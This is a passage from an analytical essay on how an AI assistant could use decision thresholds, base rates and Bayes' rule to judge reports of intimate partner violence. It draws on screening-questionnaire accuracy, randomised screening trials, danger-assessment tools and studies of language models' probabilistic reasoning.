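| 10% | 0.056 | **0.115** | 0 |
| 50% | −0.700 | **0.078** | 0 |
| 80% | −3.250 | −0.050 | **0** |

A decision curve plots these figures across the whole range of thresholds. For HARK, responding to everyone is best at thresholds below 3.6%, the chance of abuse that remains after four answers of "no". Between 3.6% and 74%, it is best to respond only to the women who answered "yes" to at least one question. Above 74%, a "yes" is not enough evidence, and it is better to respond to nobody based on the test alone. So an assistant can give a response with a 1% threshold, which does little harm if mistaken, to every woman who describes her relationship, but it should find out more before calling a relationship abusive.

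Net benefit also helps decide whether HARK should require two "yes" answers. The stricter rule falsely labels 2,550 fewer women but misses 4,350 more who are abused. It is better only if a false label is at least 1.7 times as bad as a miss, which corresponds to a threshold of about 63%. The rule would be too strict for deciding whom to tell about a hotline, but it could suit a response that does serious damage when it is mistaken.

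### Objections to weighing the errors

Some people will object that missed abuse sometimes ends in a woman being killed, and that no number of break-ups is as bad as a death. They argue that there is therefore no ratio between the two harms, and that a threshold can't be set without one.

The first premise is true. The second is less secure than it sounds, because an assistant chooses between replies that usually change the chance of a death or a break-up only a little. People who drive to a party accept a small risk of death for something that matters much less than a relationship. Even if both premises hold, someone must still decide when the assistant should speak. Vickers and colleagues point out that a doctor can't use a predicted risk of 40% without knowing whether that is high or low. An assistant that calls relationships abusive at 40% but not at 30% is treating a miss as about twice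 as bad as a false label, even if nobody chose that ratio. This doesn't show that the ratio is right, or that the two harms can be measured on one scale.

People who disagree about the ratio may still choose the same policy. Responding only to the women HARK flags is the best of the three policies both for someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false label and for someone who thinks a false label is twice as bad as a miss. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of them holds a view outside that range.

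Treating a miss as infinitely bad, to honour the value of a life, would lower the threshold to zero, because any chance of abuse multiplied by an infinite loss outweighs every finite loss. The assistant would have to give its strongest warning to everyone, even a woman whose boyfriend forgot to buy milk. Forgetting milk is no evidence of abuse, but the chance of abuse is still not zero. The rule also fails when either choice could lead to death. Telling an abused woman to leave may get her killed, and so may saying nothing. With an infinite loss on both sides, the formula has no answer, and the assistant would still have to compare the two chances of death. *Decision curve analysis revisited* avoids these cases by assuming that the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1.

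A more difficult objection is that the formula adds together harms to different people. A miss mainly hurts the woman, but much of the harm from a false label falls on her boyfriend, who is not in the conversation. In medicine, the same patient usually bears the harm of both errors, so the patient's own values can set the ratio. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. The woman can decide how much risk of a needless break-up to accept for herself, but she has no authority to accept that risk for her boyfriend.

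The calculation can easily include his losses. Suppose missing abuse harms her by 2 points, and wrongly calling the relationship abusive harms each of them by 1 point. Counting only her losses gives a threshold of 33%, while counting his as well gives 50%. But this doesn't fully answer the objection that it may be unfair to make him bear a loss for other people's benefit, even if doing so minimizes the total loss. Someone who holds that view could give his losses extra weight, or require a minimum level of evidence before the assistant condemns a person it has not heard from. Neither change would much affect milder responses, such as asking her whether she is afraid, because he loses almost nothing from them.

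A friend's bad advice affects one couple, but an assistant has millions of conversations about relationships. Harms too small to notice in any one conversation add up, so it seems wrong to set thresholds one conversation at a time.

The total harm and the total benefit both grow with the number of conversations. Imagine a million conversations in which 15% of the women are being abused and every woman receives a hotline number. If an unneeded number takes ten seconds to read, the other 850,000 women together spend about 2,400 hours reading it. If the number helps one abused woman in a thousand, it helps 150 women, or one for about every 16 hours of other women's reading. That ratio would be the same in a thousand conversations or a billion, so scale alone does not move the threshold.

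Scale does matter when the costs change with repetition. If people see a hotline number after every complaint about the washing-up, they may stop reading it, and it won't help the woman who needs it. Scale also matters because an assistant with a mistaken cost ratio makes the same mistake in every similar conversation, whereas some people's friends may be too quick to see abuse and others' too slow. This is a good reason to work harder on estimating the ratio, though it doesn't show whether the present one is too high or too low.

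### Whether AI models can follow a threshold

A threshold achieves little if an assistant doesn't act on it. Researchers have tested something close to this by telling language models the penalty for a wrong answer and letting them decline to answer. The same formula applies, with the probability that the answer is correct replacing the probability of abuse.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost points, with a penalty that ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question, including very hard exam questions that they mostly got wrong. Their scores on those questions improved when the researchers applied the threshold formula to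 each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer.

Newer evidence on whether models follow a stated confidence threshold is mixed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual benchmarks penalise models for admitting uncertainty, and proposes stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tried declined more often as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. Moon's own tests used small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. *Reinforcement Learning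 Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to fix this, so the weakness may not last.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better at weighing errors. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, and also penalizes models for declining questions they could have answered. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini still scored higher after penalties, largely because it declined more often when a mistake would have been heavily penalized or the question had no proper answer.

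In all these tests, the researchers knew the correct response to each question, but an assistant's developer rarely knows the correct response to a stranger's question about a boyfriend. A developer who tells an assistant that missing abuse is nine times as bad as a false label should therefore not assume that the instruction works. The developer could test it by sending the same message many times with the nine and many times with a one in its place, then comparing the replies. Applying the formula outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, would require a reliable estimate of the chance of abuse.

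## Base rates and what a warning sign is worth

Applying a decision threshold requires an estimate of how likely abuse is. That estimate starts from the base rate, the share of relationships in the group being judged that are abusive, and the details of the case then move it up or down. Because base rates differ, the same "yes" to a HARK question can make abuse likely for a woman from one group but still unlikely for a woman from another.

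### Bayes' rule in counts of women

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with new evidence, and it is easiest to follow in counts. Imagine 10,000 women, of whom 2%, or 200, have suffered abuse in the past year. HARK has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 160 of the 200. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. Altogether, 650 women answer "yes" to at least one question, and only 160 of them, about 25%, have suffered abuse. This share is the test's positive predictive value.

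If half of the 10,000 women have suffered abuse, HARK flags 4,000 of them and 250 of the others, so its positive predictive value is 94%. The questions are as accurate as before, but there are fewer women whom HARK could flag by mistake.

| Base rate | Abused women flagged | Other women flagged | Positive predictive value | Chance of abuse after four "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 0.4% |
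| 7% | 560 | 465 | 55% | 1.6% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 74% | 3.6% |
| 23% | 1,840 | 385 | 83% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |

The 7% row uses the share of American women who report partner violence in the past year. That figure comes from *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and for Caregiver Abuse*, a 2025 evidence review by Feltner, Peat and colleagues for the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force. 15% is the rate in American primary care, and 23% is the rate among the women in London on whom Sohal and colleagues tested HARK.

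The same calculation is quicker in odds. A "yes" on HARK comes from 80% of abused women and 5% of other women, so it is 16 times as common among abused women. This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the sign is as evidence of abuse. A base rate of 15% means odds of 15 to 85. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 240 to 85, or a probability of 74%. Four "no" answers have a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 95, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability from 15% to 3.6%.

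### Base-rate neglect

People often ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argued that people predict by resemblance, choosing the outcome that best fits their impression of a case and giving little or no weight to how common that outcome is.

In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. The researchers told some participants that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first group, because 70/30 is 5.44 times 30/70. The two groups nevertheless gave essentially the same probabilities.

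Doctors make a related mistake with test results. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a group where 1% of women have breast cancer. Among 1,000 women, the test flags 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't, so only about 7% of those flagged have the disease. Physicians asked for this figure have given the sensitivity instead, confusing how often sick patients test positive with how often patients who test positive are sick. Eddy described this confusion in 1982, and Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, calls it the inverse fallacy. Someone makes the same mistake if they read that most controlling men check their partners' phones and conclude that most men who check their partners' phones are controlling.

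People are less likely to make the mistake when they are given counts instead of probabilities. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) presented such problems in counts, about half of the answers were exactly right and came from sound Bayesian reasoning.

Koehler (1996) argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. Koehler read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that how much depends on the task. Koehler added that few real decisions fit the simple textbook problem. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but perhaps overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. Much of the evidence for base-rate neglect also comes from problems with very low base rates and very accurate tests, where ignoring the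 base rate causes the largest errors.

Koehler found that people give more weight to base rates they have learned from experience. A shelter worker and a couples counsellor may therefore each have a good sense of the base rates among their own clients. If both read the message about the phone-checking boyfriend, they could disagree sharply without either neglecting base rates, because the woman who wrote it belongs to neither group of clients.

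### An error in the published HARK figures

Experts can get these calculations wrong in print. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force reports 81,000 true positives among 100,000 women, which is impossible at its stated base rate of 15%. It also reports 5,000 false positives and a positive predictive value of 83%, but 81,000 out of 86,000 is 94%. The correct predictive value at that base rate is 74%.

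Somebody apparently calculated HARK's true and false positives by multiplying each rate by all 100,000 women, which leaves out the base rate. HARK's figures are 81% (its sensitivity before rounding down) and 5% of the whole group. A draft of the evidence review, *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse* (2024), published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, shows the same pattern for the Woman Abuse Screening Tool, which has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. The draft lists 87,484 true positives and 11,000 false positives, which are about 87% and exactly 11% of all 100,000 women. This pattern makes it seem less likely that somebody copied HARK's 80,750 true negatives into the wrong place. Leaving out the base rate has the same effect as assuming that half the women have suffered abuse, which is why the counts imply 94%, as in the last row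 of the table.

The predictive values seem to come from the studies that tested the questionnaires. Sohal and colleagues found the 83% in their own sample, where the base rate was 23%. The 56% that AHRQ gives for the other questionnaire fits a base rate of 14%, the rate in the study that tested it. A predictive value is no longer correct when applied to a group with a different base rate.

The reviewers knew the method, because in the same document they correctly calculate that a test for elder abuse with 94% sensitivity and 84% specificity has a predictive value of 24% when the base rate is 5%. But the HARK figures appeared in both the September 2024 draft and the final statement of June 2025, and they were still on the Task Force's website a year later. A doctor who trusted the 83% would expect 17 of every 100 flagged women to be falsely labeled, while the stated accuracy implies 26.

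### The base rate among people who ask

The woman with the phone-checking boyfriend had some reason to ask, and giving her the 7% rate for American women in general would ignore that. This would be as much a mistake as ignoring base rates altogether. The 15% rate from primary care is no safer to use, because the Task Force recommends screening for women without recognised signs of abuse, and she has reported a possible sign.

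Bayes' rule can adjust the base rate of abuse for which women ask an assistant about a partner. The likelihood ratio for asking is the rate at which abused women ask divided by the rate at which other women do. Suppose 7% of all women have suffered abuse. If abused women are three times as likely as other women to ask, the base rate among the women who ask is 18%. If they are ten times as likely, it is 43%, and if they are half as likely, it is under 4%.

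Abused women may not ask an AI about their relationships more often than other people do, even though trouble prompts questions. A woman whose boyfriend reads her phone has a good reason not to type the question, and one who has come to accept his rules may not see anything to ask about. Plenty of people in ordinary relationships ask about problems like forgotten birthdays. Abusive partners can ask too, so the person asking about an abusive relationship may not be the victim.

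The group also has to match the evidence. If the base rate covers all women who ask about a partner, the phone-checking is new information and should change the estimate. If it covers only women who ask about phone-checking, the estimate already accounts for it, and counting it again would exaggerate the danger.

A survey could estimate the right base rate by asking a random sample of adults whether they had consulted an AI system about a partner and giving them a long abuse questionnaire, such as the Composite Abuse Scale. Researchers would not have to contact women through accounts their partners might read. Estimating a rate near 15% to within three percentage points would take about 540 people who had consulted an AI system about a partner. Roughly 8% of adult internet users have discussed relationship problems with an AI system, so the survey would need at least 6,800 respondents. It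 would need more after excluding those who asked only about family or flatmates.

A developer could instead invite a random sample of users who had asked about a partner to complete the questionnaire. Unlike the survey, this would link the answers to the users' messages, but the invitation itself could put a woman in danger. The people who accepted would also differ from those who declined. Even in the waiting rooms where Sohal and colleagues recruited, the response rate was only 54%.

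The groups for which rates are easier to find are poor substitutes. Clinic studies question women who came for medical care, whether or not they were worried about anything at home, and Sohal and colleagues left out any woman who came with another adult, who might have been a controlling partner. People who ring an abuse hotline have usually decided that something is seriously wrong, so their rate of abuse is probably much too high for people asking about sulking. Forum posters write messages more like hers, but they choose stories that will interest an audience, and the commenters' verdict isn't a reference standard. Researchers could adjust any of these rates if they knew how the group differed from people who ask assistants, but finding out would take much the same survey.

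This uncertainty doesn't affect whether to give a hotline number, because any base rate from 5% to 50% is above the illustrative 2% threshold. It can affect whether to call the relationship abusive, for which the illustrative threshold is 50%. After a "yes" on HARK, the chance of abuse would be 46% with a 5% base rate and 94% with a 50% base rate.

### Accuracy changes with the population too

The table of predictive values assumes that HARK stays equally accurate as the base rate changes, but real tests often don't. Feltner and colleagues report results for the Abuse Assessment Screen, a questionnaire, in two settings. In an American emergency department, it detected 92% of current abuse and correctly cleared 55% of the other patients. In Spanish antenatal clinics, it detected only 51% of past-year abuse but correctly cleared 86% of the other women. In the Spanish study, it detected 12%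 of current abuse at the first-trimester visit. Some of these differences arise because the studies used different reference standards and one left out a question.

For people who write to an assistant, specificity is the bigger worry. HARK was negative for 95% of the women in London who had not suffered abuse, but many of them presumably had no complaint about their partners. A woman who writes after a painful quarrel may well say that her partner humiliated her, even if the relationship isn't abusive. Suppose HARK's specificity among such women were 80%. A "yes" would then be only 4 times as common among abused women as among the others, instead of 16 times. Even at a base rate of 30%, its predictive value would be 63%, compared with 74% at a base rate of 15% and the original specificity. So someone who raises the base rate because these women are worried, but keeps HARK's published accuracy,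 will probably overestimate the chance of abuse.

The reference standard can also be wrong. AHRQ notes that some apparent false positives may be abused women who answered "no" on the longer questionnaire because disclosing the abuse was uncomfortable. The effect of such errors depends on the base rate. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) finds that imperfect reference labels in medicine mainly distort measured sensitivity when a disease is rare and measured specificity when it is common. If a perfect test for abuse were checked against a questionnaire that misses one abused woman in ten, the test would appear to have a specificity of 98% at a base rate of 15%, but only 81% at a base rate of 70%. At the higher rate, abused women whom the questionnaire missed would make up a larger share of those it recorded as not abused.

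### Common signs and rare signs

Each detail in a woman's story has its own likelihood ratio, which is the share of abusive relationships with that detail divided by the share of other relationships with it. The next table compares jealousy with strangulation, starting from a base rate of 15%. The percentages are invented, though the 25% for jealousy is close to what Simmons and Swahnberg found among Swedish women generally.

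| Sign | Abusive relationships with it | Other relationships with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of abuse if present | Chance of abuse if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jealousy | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| Strangulation | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 95% | 14% |

Jealousy is weak evidence of abuse because it is also common in couples where there is no abuse. Strangulation is strong evidence, but a woman's report that it has never happened barely lowers the probability that she is being abused. The absence of jealousy would lower it more. An assistant that asks only about severe violence will therefore learn a lot from an occasional "yes" but very little from the far more frequent "no".

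A warning sign is evidence of abuse only if it is more common in abusive relationships than in others, however rare it is. Few boyfriends keep parrots, but if parrots are equally rare in both kinds of relationship, mentioning one isn't evidence of abuse. Strangulation is a special case because it is itself physical violence. If a man strangled his partner against her will, that already meets the standard definition of intimate partner violence (IPV), and the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the account is accurate. Danger assessments are meant to address the separate question of whether it predicts a killing.

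People tend to overrate common signs. In experiments since about 1980, they judged a frequent cue to be more strongly linked to an outcome than a rare cue that predicted it equally well. Shavit treats this as neglect of a second base rate, the frequency of the sign itself. Suppose one sign appears in 24 relationships, 18 of them abusive, and another appears in 8, 6 of them abusive. For each sign, 75% of the relationships are abusive, but the first sign has three times as many memorable cases. Shavit's proposal that people can neglect either base rate separately is untested, but the tendency to overrate common signs is well documented. Someone who has read hundreds of accounts of abuse will have seen jealousy in most of them, and may forget how often it appears in accounts of relationships without abuse.

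### Several signs in one story

Suppose the woman adds that her boyfriend also asks where she has been and wants her location. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the three signs is correct only if the signs are independent once we know whether the relationship is abusive. These three probably aren't, because a man made anxious by an earlier partner's affair might do all of them for that reason.

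Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much correlated errors weaken agreeing evidence in an artificial example. Three reports about a hidden fact came from the same source, and each was right 65% of the time. When the reports agreed, they were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors was 0.3, 1.3 if it was 0.6, and only one if they always agreed. If three signs of abuse behaved like those reports, they would raise a 15% chance of abuse to 53% when independent, 34% at a correlation of 0.3, 28% at 0.6, and 25% when the second and third only repeated the first.

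The assistant also learns about every sign from her. She may exaggerate them all if she is furious tonight, or play them down if she is protecting him. Telling the story to a second assistant doesn't fix this. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents sharing a model family or a source may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. The same is largely true of two assistants that both call him controlling after reading the same two sentences.

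### How well AI models use base rates

*CogBias* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4, an older model, neglected base rates about as often as people do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are also well out of date. The models read about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated who was the doctor before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the assumptions they stated.

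However, in at least 99% of trials the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. If that chance is zero, anyone who performs surgery must be a doctor, and the base rate no longer matters. Similarly, an assistant that assumed no healthy couple ever shares locations would treat location sharing as proof of an unhealthy relationship. When Vitali and Banaji first asked Claude how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it then gave a 100% chance that the person who performed surgery was a doctor in all 210 sessions. When they asked that question last, its typical answer was 95%. Both models also condemned a hypothetical person for reasoning from the same base rates, which concerned gender.

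The best current models do the arithmetic almost perfectly when they have all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 puzzles that stated the base rate, the reliability of each report and how strongly the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in all but one or two. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to reports that agreed. GPT-6 Luna gave them too little weight and repeated the stated base rate in more than half of its answers.

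The researchers also told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. This made the two accurate models worse whenever the extra reports contained some new information. A developer who told an assistant to treat related warning signs as one could make it worse in the same way.

An ordinary chat doesn't come with these numbers, so the assistant has to supply its own base rate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models updated their estimates reasonably well as they saw more flips of a biased coin, and that most of their errors came from poor starting assumptions. *MoBayes* (2026) attributes a similar weakness in medical diagnosis to training data. A language model working alone gave too much probability to diseases that medical texts mention often, and did much worse on rare ones. Contented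 couples probably write less about their relationships than unhappy ones, so a model may start with too high a base rate of abuse. But unhappy couples often describe abuse as ordinary conflict, which could make the model's base rate too low.

The order in which a woman tells her story may also matter. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged whether a defendant was guilty, and they were much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. An AI system might therefore treat a woman's situation as less dangerous if she mentions being choked and then adds some small complaints than if she ends with the choking.

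*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, found that extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions models drew from evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather. An assistant might therefore interpret a user's answers well but still ask the wrong questions.

None of these experiments used messages about relationships, but a developer could repeat the engineers-and-lawyers experiment with such messages. The developer would give an assistant the woman's message, say that the base rate of abuse among such writers is 2%, and ask for the chance of abuse, then repeat this in a new conversation with a base rate of 50%. Converted to odds, the second answer should be 49 times the first. To find the base rate the assistant uses when nobody states one, the developer could ask for the chance of abuse given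 only the sentence "I have a question about my boyfriend" and compare the answer with the survey's figure.

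## What screening and danger assessment have shown in practice

Doctors, police officers and social workers were asking standard questions about partner violence long before people asked chatbots for relationship advice, and researchers have checked many of the results. Short questionnaires can find much of the abuse, but screening has seldom reduced it. Tools that estimate how much danger a woman is in have often given low ratings to women whose partners later hurt or killed them.

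### How accurate the questionnaires are

Feltner and colleagues found 17 studies that tested 14 short questionnaires. For abuse in the past year, sensitivity ranged from 26% to 87% and specificity from 80% to about 96%. The accuracy of questionnaires about current abuse varied even more. The table compares four results by applying each to a group of 1,000 people in which 150 are abused, the rate in American primary care.

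| Questionnaire and where researchers tested it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abused people found | Abused people missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaT, US urgent care | 94% | 38% | 141 | 9 | 527 |
| Abuse Assessment Screen, US emergency department | 92% | 55% | 138 | 12 | 383 |
| Ongoing Abuse Screen, same emergency department | 60% | 90% | 90 | 60 | 85 |
| WAST-Short, Spanish antenatal clinics | 26% | 96% | 39 | 111 | 34 |

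The emergency department gives the fairest comparison, because both questionnaires were tried on the same 856 patients. Switching from the Ongoing Abuse Screen to the Abuse Assessment Screen would find 48 more abused people but also flag 298 more people who were not abused, or about six false labels for each extra case. The switch is worthwhile for any response with a decision threshold below about 14%. That would include handing out a leaflet, but not telling someone that her partner is an abuser.

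The top and bottom rows differ partly because of what the questions ask. STaT ("slapped, things and threatened") asks whether a woman has ever had a partner who slapped or pushed her, threw or broke things, or threatened her. A woman who left a violent man ten years ago and now lives with a gentle one should answer "yes", but a study of recent abuse will count her as a false positive. WAST-Short asks how much tension there is in the relationship and how hard it is for the couple to settle arguments. In the Spanish clinics, it missed about three-quarters of the women who had suffered abuse. The full eight-question version, which also asks about fear and violence, did far better in Canada, although not all the women there were pregnant. An assistant that asks only whether a couple argue a lot would probably miss many controlling relationships, including those in which the woman has learned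 not to argue.

Pregnant women may be especially reluctant to disclose abuse. None of the three questionnaires tried in antenatal clinics found more than two-thirds of past-year abuse. The true figures could be even lower, because 16 of the 17 studies checked the short questionnaire against another questionnaire or survey that also relied on the woman's own answers. A woman who hid the abuse on both would count as a correct negative.

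### Three trials of screening

A questionnaire can be accurate without helping anyone. The three randomised screening trials mentioned earlier differed in what they offered women who screened positive and in their comparison groups.

| Trial | What followed a positive screen | Comparison group | Odds ratio for later violence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 US primary care clinics, 2,708 women | A short video and a printed list of services | No screening and no list | 1.20 (0.68–2.13) at 12 months |
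| Same trial | Same | The list of services for every woman, without screening | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) at 12 months |
| One New Zealand emergency department, 344 women | A statement that violence is unacceptable, questions about safety, and referral options | Usual care | 0.87 (0.46–1.64) at 3 months |
| 26 Canadian clinics and emergency departments, 707 women | A note in the chart for the clinician | No screening before the visit | 0.88 (0.43–1.81) at 18 months |

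An odds ratio below 1 means that the screened women suffered less violence. None of the results is far enough from 1 to rule out chance. The trials also found no difference in mental health or in how often women used health services.

The follow-up was weak in all three trials. In Canada, researchers put the completed questionnaire in the woman's chart and left the rest to her doctor, who could choose not to act on it. Every woman in that trial, screened or not, also received a card with the numbers of local agencies and hotlines. The trial therefore tested what screening adds to the card, and can't show whether the card helped.

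The American trial came closer to testing a developer's choice between having an assistant ask about abuse first and having it give everyone the same information. Screening had no detectable advantage over giving every woman the list, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit. If screening had spared one abused woman in ten any further violence, the odds ratio would have been about 0.9, well within the range of uncertainty. That would be an excellent result for an intervention consisting of a video and a printout.

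Only the Canadian researchers clearly explained how they looked for harm. Within 14 days of questioning women, they asked how it had affected them and found no sign of harm. But it may take longer than that for a partner to find a hotline card or for a couple to break up over a false label. The American and Canadian trials also enrolled only women whom staff could see alone. An AI assistant cannot take a woman into another room, so the trial results are least reassuring for a woman whose boyfriend reads her messages.

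### Support after detection

Thirteen more trials tested ways of helping women whom screening had identified or whom researchers considered at risk. Brief help mostly failed to reduce violence. In Norway, pregnant women who had experienced violence used a tablet to watch a seven-minute video in their own language about partner violence and safety. They suffered no less violence afterwards than women who had watched a video about healthy pregnancy. Of the programmes tested, this is perhaps the most similar to a single reply from an AI assistant.

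The two clearest successes involved repeated contact during pregnancy and after birth. In one, 239 American women received home visits, which for some included six sessions about partner violence, each lasting 15 to 25 minutes. Two years later, those who had the sessions reported modestly less violence than those who had only the ordinary visits, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In the other, African American women in Washington, D.C., received four to eight counselling sessions during pregnancy and two afterwards. Among those who had reported partner violence at the start, counselling roughly halved the odds of further episodes. Two of the counselled women had very premature babies, compared with nine in the comparison group.

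It is hard to tell which part of the Washington programme worked, because the counsellors also addressed smoking and depression. Of the women who had reported violence, 62% were depressed, and Feltner and colleagues suggest that treating depression may explain the healthier births. Regular contact does not always reduce violence. A programme in Hawaii sent visitors to new mothers for three years, but the fall in violence was too small to distinguish from chance.

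Some programmes helped women without reducing violence. In Australia, trained family doctors offered one to six counselling sessions to women who were afraid of their partners. These women suffered as much abuse as those receiving usual care but were less depressed. In Hong Kong, abused women who received one session, 12 weekly phone calls and access to a 24-hour hotline reported less depression and less psychological abuse, but physical and sexual violence did not clearly fall.

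So detecting abuse does little good unless useful help follows. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force still recommends screening women of reproductive age, but says the benefit depends on ongoing support with several components. An assistant that correctly recognises coercive control, adds a hotline number and ends the conversation offers roughly what failed in most of these trials.

### When she raises the matter herself

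The trials tested screening on women who had come to a clinic for other reasons. The woman whose boyfriend checks her phone asked about him unprompted, which could make a reply either more or less useful than screening.

She may be readier to act than a woman whose nurse brings up violence during a blood pressure check, and might be hoping for the list of services that the other woman throws away. But screening is supposed to help by uncovering abuse that nobody has mentioned, and she has already mentioned the phone. If she half knows that something is wrong, a label is less useful to her than help deciding what to do.

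Most of the trials also judged success by whether the violence decreased. That depends largely on the abusive partner, but an assistant talks only to the woman. A reply that leaves her less isolated or less inclined to blame herself may be worth giving even if his behaviour doesn't change. The Australian result for depression makes this plausible, although the women in that study had a doctor who knew them.

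The trials give developers good reason to doubt that a single well-judged reply will reduce violence, but little reason to think that replying is pointless. An assistant that could safely return to the subject over several weeks would be more like the programmes that worked. But in those programmes a person did the visiting and counselling, so a new trial would have to test whether an assistant could have the same effect.

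### Campbell's Danger Assessment

Some tools assume that a woman is being abused and estimate how likely her partner is to injure or kill her. Jacquelyn Campbell, a nursing researcher now at Johns Hopkins University, developed the best known, the Danger Assessment, in 1985. The woman first marks each assault in the past year on a calendar and scores its severity from 1, for a slap or push without injury, to 5, for a wound from a weapon. She then answers 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether her partner has tried to choke her, whether there is a gun in the house and whether he controls most of her daily activities.

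Campbell, Webster and colleagues tested the Danger Assessment in *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide* by comparing women whose partners had killed them with abused women who were still alive. The odds ratio for being killed was about 20 if the partner had used a weapon against the woman or threatened her with one, 15 for threats to kill, 10 for attempted choking, 9 for violent and constant jealousy, and 5 for control of most of her daily activities. Choking is therefore a sign of danger as well as evidence of abuse. But people who had known the dead women answered for them, and they may have remembered the signs more readily because they knew the women had been killed, which would exaggerate these ratios.

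A score of 4 or more was meant to indicate great danger. Of the women who died, 83% had scored that high, but so had almost 40% of those who lived. Suppose, for illustration, that partners kill one in every 1,000 abused women in a year. Among 100,000 abused women, the tool would flag 83 of the 100 who would be killed and about 40,000 others. A flagged woman's chance of being killed that year would be about 1 in 480, roughly twice the average for abused women.

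A revised version with 20 questions gives more weight to the most telling answers. *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide*, a systematic review, reports a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 86% for killings and attempted killings. In the same imaginary group, the revised version would flag 79 of the women who were going to die and about 14,000 others, so a flagged woman's chance of being killed would be about 1 in 180. The review also reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, which is the chance that a randomly chosen woman whose partner killed her, or tried to, scores higher than a randomly chosen abused woman whose partner did neither. Guessing would give 0.5. Even with an AUC this high, false alarms far outnumber deaths because killings are so rare.

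Campbell and colleagues described two errors that apply equally to an assistant. Women in extreme danger may go unnoticed if the cut-off is too high, while a lower cut-off may frighten women needlessly and cause suspects to lose their liberty unfairly if it is set too low. They advised practitioners to treat the score as a guide, and warned those deciding on bail or sentences that more than a third of the women who lived had also scored 4 or more.

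A low score gives only limited reassurance, and so does a woman's own belief that she is safe. Almost half of the murdered women had not recognised how much danger they were in. If a user says that her boyfriend has choked her but would never really hurt her, an assistant should give the choking more weight than her reassurance.

American police use a shorter version with 11 questions, called the Lethality Screen, which its designers deliberately made sensitive. *The Lethality Screen* (2017) followed 254 people recruited at the scene of police calls and interviewed again about seven months later. The screen had flagged 92–93% of those who then suffered severe or near-lethal violence, but also 79% of those who did not. If 15% of women screened this way are going to suffer severe violence, a flag raises the chance only to 17%. The absence of a flag is more informative, because it lowers the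 chance to about 6%.

Researchers have also adapted danger assessment for women to use themselves. Nancy Glass and colleagues built a computer program that combined Campbell's questions with others about what mattered most to the woman, such as her privacy or her children's wellbeing. The program estimated her danger and let her decide whether to leave. After one session, the 90 abused women who tried it were less conflicted about what to do, though the study didn't show that they were safer.

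### DASH in Britain

Most British police forces adopted a checklist called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) in 2009. An officer asks the victim 27 questions, then uses her answers and their own judgment to grade her risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. If the grade is high, several agencies may draw up a joint safety plan for her.

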